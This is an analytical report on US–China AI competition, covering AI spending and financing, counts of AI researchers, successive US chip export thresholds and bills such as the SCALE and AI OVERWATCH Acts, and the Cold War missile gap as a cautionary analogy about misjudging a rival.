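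But American companies can raise money more easily than Chinese ones. The five biggest spenders borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, and *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's main technology share index had fallen 43% since late July. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run.

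The effects of chip shortages and weak demand are also hard to separate. InnoLight, a Chinese maker of the optical parts that link AI chips, grew its mainland revenue only 7.7% in the first half of 2026, while its overseas revenue tripled. Lee takes this as a sign of weak demand at home, but a company that can't get chips has little use for parts to connect them. Stan reports that Alibaba and Tencent expect the new American curbs to slow their AI growth, which would leave them less revenue to pay for more chips.

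Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the tighter limit for now. Chinese AI capex is on course to double although the companies' AI revenue is still small, and buyers are paying several times the American price for smuggled servers. Wright may prove correct if chips become easier to get, because the companies can't keep doubling their spending with negative cash flow.

### How far lower costs narrow the gap

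Moody's argues that China's lower costs partly make up for its lower spending. Facilities, cooling, land and labour all cost less per megawatt there, but the published summaries don't include an estimate of how much of the gap this closes.

By ChinaTalk's figures, building a 400-megawatt data centre in China and filling it with Huawei systems costs $6.6 billion, of which $2.4 billion is construction. At American construction prices, the total would be $8.2 billion, or 24% more. If all Chinese capex went into data centres like this, $140 billion would be equivalent to roughly $174 billion at American construction prices, and the American lead in Moody's figures would fall from 5.6 times to about 4.5 times.

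That difference is real but covers only buildings. Chips cost China more for the same performance, and by ChinaTalk's figures a dollar buys about a quarter less computing power there overall. Using that figure instead would put the American lead at about 7.5 times.

### $150 billion for 2% of the chips

Spending can also make a country look stronger than it is. The New York Times article *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has spent more than $150 billion over a decade on building a chip industry. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP) told the Times that Chinese companies would probably make 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms in 2026.

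Fist's 2% almost certainly refers to computing power, although the article refers to the number of chips. Huawei alone should make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia. Measured by performance, however, Chinese output is about 2.4% of that of American companies according to IFP's own estimates, close to Fist's figure.

The $150 billion may be a large underestimate. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* says that state-linked and private companies have invested tens of billions more. But the money paid for a whole industry, including factories for the ordinary chips in cars and appliances, so dividing it by China's AI chip output would be unfair. The $150 billion is also less impressive next to the $164.9 billion of capital expenditure that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together had in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

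The low output doesn't show that the subsidies failed either. Export controls keep Chinese factories from buying ASML's best lithography machines, and subsidies can't quickly overcome that. Fist also said that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory as Chinese ones in 2026. He presumably meant HBM, for which Epoch AI estimates a similar gap between Nvidia and Huawei's Chinese suppliers. If memory is the main limit on Chinese AI chip production, a few billion dollars spent on HBM factories could raise output more than much larger sums for logic chips.

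## Counts of AI researchers by country

China has less money and fewer chips for AI than the United States, but it has plenty of researchers. According to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese*, Jensen Huang objected in 2025 to new limits on exports of Nvidia's H20 by saying that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and "you're not going to stop them from advancing AI". Fortune (2025) and Sarawak Tribune's *China home to 50% of world’s AI researchers* reported a different claim, that half of them are in China. The evidence that half are of Chinese origin is much better than the evidence that half are in China.

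### The study behind the claim

The figure most likely comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. MacroPolo's researchers sampled people with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions that year. They recorded where each person took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked, and used the country of the first degree as the person's origin. By that measure, 47% of the sample was Chinese, up from 29% in 2019. The New York Times wrote that China was generating "almost half the world's top A.I. researchers", in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, but Huang left out the word "top".

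"Chinese" here means anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university, including people who have worked in California for twenty years. It excludes Chinese citizens who went to university abroad.

Two groups repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 papers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), for the Carnegie Endowment, traced more than 10,000 authors, 40% of the total.

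| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (The Economist) | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% | 13% |
| Work at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Work at an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% | 34% |

Huang's claim about origin was roughly right for 2022 and may be too low for 2025, at least for this conference. The claim that half the researchers are in China was nearly double the true share in 2022 and still too high in 2025. The two 2025 studies differ by seven points on origin, which is a lot for samples of this size. They may have used different methods for authors whose degrees they couldn't trace.

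Graduate school explains much of the gap between where researchers come from and where they work. The Economist's chart of the 2019 sample shows that 20% of the authors earned their first degree in the United States, 51% went to graduate school there and 59% worked there. American universities recruited graduates from other countries, and American employers then kept them. This has become less common. By 2025 about three-fifths of Chinese graduates in the sample had stayed in China for further study.

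According to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, the original study's workplace figures classed employers by the location of their headquarters. A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would therefore count as working in the United States.

### Elite authors, lab staff and everyone else

The United States looks stronger among the very best researchers. MacroPolo also examined roughly the top 2% in 2022 and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

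Counts based on conference papers may also overstate China's share of AI researchers. The Economist says that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies that publish little. Its journalists therefore looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree. Those credited include marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China.

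Counts of all AI researchers differ even on which country has more. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, cites a UN-linked study that counted 63,000 in the United States and 53,000 in China, and a Nature analysis that counted 94,000 in the United States and 105,000 in China. TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes a study, probably the UN-linked one, that used a decade of publications in selected journals and conferences.

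Stanford HAI's AI Index says that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* (2026) gives the underlying figures as 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. China is missing from the top three, although the other two counts put it about level with the United States. The most likely explanation is that the database covers China poorly, so it can't support a comparison between the two countries.

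Digital Science, a data firm, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist. But 47% of the researchers in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Excluding students would lower China's count relative to the West's by about a quarter.

### Have Chinese researchers stayed in America?

Most Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. This fits an older finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five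 years. The sample of 100 is small, though, and a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten who moved to Chinese institutions was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

The bigger change is among people who might have moved to the United States. In 2019, about a third of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China worked in China. Carnegie puts the share at 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. These figures imply a fall of about 45% before the last year. The latest drop may partly reflect people who have moved but not yet updated their profiles. According to Fortune (2026), more researchers still enter the United States than leave.

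Carnegie also gives the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", but this figure almost certainly covers moves over whole careers, some made decades ago, rather than one year's immigration. It is about 21% of a sample of just over 10,000, which matches the difference between the 34% of authors who work in the United States and the 13% who took a first degree there.

DeepSeek's staff show how much China can do with researchers who have never worked or studied abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

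Some accounts of DeepSeek's team go further than the data. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model. Johnston and Zegart found 80 authors with some American affiliation, and only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The Economist's narrower claim, that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, could still be true, because many of the affiliations were short. In the 2025 study, 63% of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the US.

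### Can skilled people make up for missing chips?

Huang used the talent figure to argue that chip controls can't hold China back. The reasoning is that good researchers get more out of each chip through better training methods, model designs and software, and that China has a large share of these researchers, so a shortage of chips slows it down only a little.

There is evidence for this. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about a fifth as much compute as the United States hosted, yet their models have stayed close behind American ones. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan accepted that Chinese labs copy American models by training on their outputs (distillation). But he argued that this doesn't fully explain their progress,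 and cited the NeurIPS figure of about half as evidence of their own ability.

To make up for a fivefold shortage of compute by skill alone, Chinese developers would need methods five times as efficient as the American ones, and would have to stop American companies from adopting them. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can also use them to get more out of their chips. Johnston and Zegart found that the median DeepSeek author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, which they attribute partly to how quickly the field absorbed the company's work. Secrecy at American companies has the opposite effect, since Chinese developers can't simply read about their rivals' best ideas.

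Researchers also need chips to find better methods, because they test ideas by training models. Chinese institutions employ about 41% of NeurIPS authors, while Chinese companies can use roughly 14% of the world's compute. American institutions employ 34%, and the United States hosts about 72%. This gives the United States about six times as much compute per author as China. Most of these chips serve users or run other commercial work, so the ratio for research alone could be quite different.

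Chinese developers don't talk or act as if skill can replace chips. DeepSeek's engineers, among the best in China, went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. Alibaba and Tencent expect the latest American curbs to slow their AI growth, and Chinese buyers still pay high prices for smuggled servers. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

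The talent figure can even support the controls. If China already has the people, chips are what it lacks, and the same researchers would achieve more with more chips. Matching American models with fewer chips would show that the controls haven't stopped China, but not that they have had no effect. Huang's prepared remarks for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), leave out the talent figure. They say that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which makes sense only if the number of chips matters.

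The controls could still backfire if scarcity pushes Chinese researchers to work harder on efficiency, and some of their methods would remain useful after the shortage ended. Researcher counts can't be used to measure that effect, because they would look the same with or without the controls.

### Visa and security limits

Others look at the same counts and worry that America is training its rival's researchers. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of Chinese AI leaders who had trained or worked in the United States. The survey's compilers noted that the US government had sanctioned none of these leaders. In 2020 the government suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. More recently, The Economist reported that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document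 researchers' ties to institutions in China.

The worry has some basis, because most of the 80 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations now work in China. They are the company's most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Yang trained at Carnegie Mellon University.

But the limits also push away people who would have stayed. By The Economist's count, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions, or about 11% of all authors in the sample, have first degrees from Chinese universities. If a quarter of them moved to China, the Chinese share of authors by workplace would rise from 37% to 40% and the American share would fall from 32% to 29%. If all of them moved, China would lead by 48% to 21%. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 42% of Chinese university researchers in a 2021 survey felt racially profiled by the US government. They also report that many of the government's high-profile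 cases against Chinese researchers collapsed.

Supporters of immigration also use inaccurate figures. A July 2026 handout from the National Security Policy Center (2026) says that 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at American institutions after graduating. The same figure appears on a website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which uses the name of MacroPolo's project and says that only 11% of top Chinese-educated researchers work in China. MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie's successor study, which follows MacroPolo's method, finds that 69% work in China, so at most 31% could work in the United States. In 2019, the share at American institutions was 56%.

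Visa limits also can't affect researchers who never leave China, a group that includes more than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) summarises the Hoover update as arguing that neither visa curbs nor export controls alone can close America's talent gap with China. Johnston and Zegart would rather see American universities compete for researchers, which would be harder with fewer visas.

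## Performance thresholds in US chip export rules

US export rules set a legal limit on a measure of chip performance. An American company can normally sell China a chip below the limit without a licence, but a chip above it needs a licence that officials will probably refuse. Nvidia has responded to most new limits with a chip that falls just below them, and each of these chips kept the capabilities that the limit did not cover.

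### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and links able to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second to other chips. The department later named the performance measure TPP. Officials evidently drew the limits around Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

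The rules restricted only chips that reached both the arithmetic and link-speed limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two speeds. The A800 was an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with links slowed from 900 to 400. Both chips kept their full AI arithmetic speed, so an H800 still counts as one H100e.

The slower links did some harm, but not much. If a training step spent 8 seconds on arithmetic and 2 seconds exchanging results at 900 gigabytes a second, cutting the exchange speed to 400 would lengthen the step from 10 seconds to 12.5. The real loss was probably smaller, because Nvidia slowed only the links inside each server, not the network between servers. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

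### October 2023: TPP and performance density

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test for the speed of links between chips. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for export to China, which ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 there.

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to get round. Nvidia could have divided an H100 into four small chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, and Chinese companies could have bought four times as many. Officials therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. Each of the four small chips would have the same density as the H100, about 19, and would still need a licence. For data-centre chips, the limits were:

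| TPP | Performance density | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify officials first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify officials first |

Nvidia's H20 fits none of these rows. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Nvidia kept the H100's full-size die of 814 square millimetres but disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which lowered the performance density to 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

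The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's workstation cards presumably fall under this exemption, although Chinese companies have ordered millions of them for AI.

### The H20 and the limits on memory

The H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory, at 4 terabytes a second, is faster than the H100's. The H20 can therefore produce answers for a single user up to a fifth faster than the H100, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its arithmetic speed.

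The H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. They were also appealing because they run Nvidia's CUDA software platform, which Chinese companies prefer to anything their own suppliers offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

The H20 can look stronger against the H100 under the US supercomputer rule than under the chip rule. In a July letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s. It calculated that about 4,550 of them reach 200 PFLOPS in FP32, the threshold at which US rules treat a cluster as a supercomputer. This implies 44 trillion FP32 operations per second for each H20. An H100 does 67 trillion, so an H20 counts as two-thirds of an H100 under the supercomputer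 rule but about a seventh under the chip rule.

The first US limit on memory, in December 2024, covered stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold separately but not those inside a finished chip like the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. According to *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, from the House Select Committee on China, the restriction closely followed a committee report on how the H20 had helped companies like DeepSeek. Press reports put the new limit on memory speed at 1,400 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia's next card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, reportedly ran at 1,398.

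The government reversed the H20 ban in July 2025. The 2022 and 2023 limits had steered Nvidia towards this chip, which was poor for training but good for serving users. When officials decided that serving users mattered too, they had to adopt a different measure.

### January 2026: the H200 rule

Under the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000.

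Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American buyers. They must also name any remote users in China, and an independent US laboratory must check a sample of the chips against their stated specifications.

The rule also limits volume. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed 50% of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch. This makes it much harder for Nvidia to sell another chip designed only for China, as it did with the H20. Such a chip would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero under a literal reading of the rule.

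The cap lets Nvidia send one more H200 to China for every two it sells in the US, so it could raise its allowance by selling these old chips cheaply to American buyers.

The rule contains no fee. President Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the sales, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge became a tax on imports. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, and officials still presume they will refuse licences to ship them straight to China. The chips therefore have to go through the United States, where they incur the duty and go to the laboratory. The duty on a chip valued at $27,000 would be $6,750.

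Case-by-case review depends on officials' discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Up to a million chips, and who goes without

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated from past sales that the 50% cap would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. The Commerce Department had approved roughly 880,000 chips by May, which is within that range. The cap will hardly grow because Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

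IFP calculated that the full amount would give Chinese AI labs about four times as much compute as China could make itself in 2026. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei alone, the ratio would be just over one. IFP's figure for Chinese production probably leaves out most chips with foreign memory.

The rule forbids sales that take chips away from American buyers but gives officials no method for deciding when that happens. IFP proposed a method and got different answers for chips Nvidia had in stock and chips it had not yet made.

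For existing stock, IFP found only weak public evidence of harm. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, which suggests that few Americans wanted them at the going price. But China reportedly paid about $27,000 per chip, while American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000, and some American companies might have bought at the lower price. Large buyers often negotiate discounts, so answering the question would require Nvidia's private order data.

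For new production the evidence is much stronger. The H200 competes with newer chips for TSMC's wafers, packaging and HBM, and suppliers had sold out of all three for much of 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a Blackwell B200 uses eight stacks of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000:

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,800) ≈ 1.7

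Each new H200 for China would therefore cost 1.7 times its own computing power in B200s that Nvidia couldn't make.

IFP assumes that the B200s would have gone to American buyers, partly because about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If only three-quarters had, the American loss would still be about 1.3 times China's gain. The result depends more on the assumption that memory makers cannot increase their output at all, which is reasonable for 2026 but less so over several years.

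Nvidia's decisions support IFP's point. It made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then moved that capacity to its Rubin chips while waiting for Beijing's approval. By IFP's method, those H200s displaced about 190,000 B200s. In November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

### November 2026: a limit on rented compute

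The remote-access rule of 19 November sets a limit for a whole data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, roughly a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

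An operator could try to stay under the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for serving users.

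The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given most countries an import allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100e. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The caps on national totals would have been fairly easy to check, because officials would have been adding up exports they had licensed themselves.

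### Capping China's total at 10%

John Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2025, asking it to limit China's total compute to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it imports (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He also wanted any chip sold to China to be at most slightly better than the best one China could make at commercial scale.

Moolenaar argued for a limit on total computing power because limits on single chips invite "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The House Select Committee on China (2025) had made a similar argument in June about a reported deal to let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fixed number of chips allows more compute every year as the chips improve.

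The cap would require US officials to estimate the compute in both countries, and the answer for China depends on what they include. The United States hosted about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would have set the cap at 1.44 million:

| What counts towards China's total, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of US compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 1.36 million | 9% |
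| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 13% |
| The same plus compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 20% |

On the narrowest count, China could have bought a little more. On the others, it was already over the limit, and the government would have refused every licence. Varying only the estimate of smuggled chips within ChinaTalk's range would move the middle row between 11% and 19%.

Errors about Chinese compute matter far more than errors about American compute. If officials underestimate American compute by a million H100e, the cap falls by 100,000, but the same error about Chinese compute leads them to allow a million too many.

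The letter, for example, cites the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, against about 14 million that American companies were deploying. Counted in chips for simplicity, a 10% cap would be 1.4 million. If that projection were right, the cap would leave room for 1.2 million imports. Huawei probably made about 800,000 chips, which would leave room for only 600,000 imports, so the government's undercount would have doubled the permitted sales.

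China could exploit the cap by hiding data centres and imports, and chip sellers would have a reason to prefer low estimates of Chinese production. Sellers could also argue for a high American total, for instance by counting planned data centres or chips that do not yet have power.

### The SCALE Act's 110% limit

In April 2026 Moolenaar put a revised version into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It would bar exports of any chip more than 10% better than the best chip China makes at scale. "At scale" means that China makes enough of that one chip to meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware in China and a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran. If no Chinese chip meets that test, officials would have to refuse all exports.

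The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would have to estimate how well each Chinese chip performs, how many China makes and how many its companies want. Performance is fairly easy to test once someone has bought a chip, but output and demand are much harder to estimate.

On current estimates, no Chinese chip would qualify. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, about 15% of Chinese demand, which is reportedly more than 5 million chips. But the 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, so officials might count them as one product. Together they would meet 21% of demand, and their share would pass the 25% threshold if officials estimated demand at 4.2 million chips instead of 5 million. Small choices like these could change a complete ban into permission to sell some chips.

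The limit would then depend on which chip officials chose. The bill requires measures of processing power, links and memory, but the best Chinese chip on one measure may not be the best on another. If officials applied the 110% to each measure separately, the results would be:

| Qualifying Chinese chip | TPP limit | Memory limit (TB/s) | Could Nvidia sell the H20? | Could it sell the H200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
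| None | No exports | No exports | No | No |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,800 | 1.8 | No, memory too fast | No |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4.4 | Yes, on these two measures | No |
| Ascend 910C | 14,100 | 3.5 | No, memory too fast | No |

The H200 would fail under every estimate, so the bill would reverse the January policy. The 910C would qualify only if officials counted just the chips with dies made in China, since the bill excludes chips from foreign factories.

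Undercounting Chinese production would tighten the 110% limit but loosen the 10% cap. The limit would have depended heavily on which of the government's two 2025 estimates was used. With 200,000 Chinese chips a year, no model would have come near a quarter of demand, so the bill would have banned all sales. With "a few million" Ascend 910Cs, that chip would probably have qualified. Nvidia would therefore benefit from high estimates of Huawei's output, and Huawei from low ones, because a ban would protect Huawei from competition. Huawei could also spread its production over more models so that none reached 25%.

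Overestimates would be hard to undo because the limit can't fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary of Commerce identifies a specific threat to national security. If officials had set the limit in December 2025 on the assumption that Huawei would make millions of 910Cs, it would normally have stayed that high even after Huawei's output turned out to be about 430,000.

The bill also keeps a limit on total compute and makes it stricter. Officials would presume against any licence that took the compute of China and the other countries above 5% of America's, counting remote access. China was at about 20% by that measure at the end of 2025, and even the low end of ChinaTalk's range gives 12 to 13%. Errors therefore matter much less for the 5% limit than for the 10% cap, but only because China is so far above it. Nearly every application would face a presumption of denial, and the 110%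 limit would rarely affect the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with one of the bill's stated aims, to crowd out Chinese chipmakers with American hardware.

Counting remote access is also difficult because the bill covers any company in which citizens of China or the other listed countries hold more than 10%. Taken literally, that includes an American startup with a co-founder who is a Chinese citizen and owns 11%.

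### Arguments over which limit to use

Limits on single chips are practical largely because anyone can check them. A company knows before it designs a chip whether it can sell it, and a laboratory can test a sample. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in favour of strict controls, said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If China can't make such chips, keeping them out forces it to use many more weak ones, which requires extra memory, power and networking.

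Supporters of limits on total computing power usually argue that developers buy clusters rather than individual chips, and IFP calculated that building clusters from weaker chips can add only modestly to the cost. They are right that governments should aim to limit the total, but estimates of China's total are too uncertain to show whether it has exceeded a cap it is close to. A cap on licensed sales, like the 50% rule, avoids most of this problem because officials can count what they approve. It does not cover smuggled chips or China's own production, but officials would not need to estimate either before deciding on a licence.

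Those who want looser controls object to both approaches. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that wide controls shrink American companies' market share and encourage "designing out", in which other countries build products with no American parts and so escape the controls. (The GAIN AI Act was a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips.) According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler defended the H200 rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country.

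Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers and kept using Nvidia's software, which supports part of the case for looser controls. But the same chips also gave China a great deal of capacity for running models, which supports the opposing case. IFP's calculation weakens the case for looser controls while memory is short, because each new H200 for China then means fewer chips for the American companies that the sales are supposed to help. The argument for selling chips already in stock is stronger.

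### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The SCALE Act seems to have made little progress in Congress. It had no cosponsors by June, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), and was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026). The 10% cap never went beyond a proposal in a letter.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone much further. House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, after Trump approved the H200. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* reports that it would give two congressional committees 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips, and that David Sacks opposed it. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*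 (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, although a similar attempt failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it.

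The package contains three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including those from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

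The Blackwell ban does not depend on an estimate of what China can make, because it is based on an American product. In a 2025 letter, Moolenaar criticised this approach, arguing that limits tied to American technology would let Chinese AI develop much faster. Such limits also become outdated. If the bill becomes law this winter, the 18 months will end in mid-2028. By then Blackwell will be well behind Nvidia's best chips, and Congress will have to decide whether it is still too good to sell.

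## How a misjudged gap affects a race

A wrong estimate of a rival's strength can distort a country's whole strategy, not just its export rules. A well-known example is the "missile gap". Between 1957 and 1961, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. The gap never existed, but the belief in it helped drive a large American build-up.

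### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik two months later. That December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

By early 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 36 ICBMs at the end of that year and 100 by mid-1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* gives a forecast of 140 to 200 by mid-1961, and the head of Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of that range. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two. The first American ICBM had entered service four months before the first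 Soviet one, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* gives two causes. Soviet missile tests and space flights deeply impressed analysts, politicians and the public. People then compared estimates of future Soviet missiles with the numbers the United States was planning to build. The agencies did not publish their estimates or make such comparisons themselves, but both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower used the agencies' conclusions in public.

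The 1958 forecast was also about what Soviet industry could build. The Soviets chose to make very few of their first ICBM, which was huge and slow to fuel, and wait for a better one. They kept this secret, so American analysts had to guess. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs, which suggests that American assumptions were a large part of the problem.

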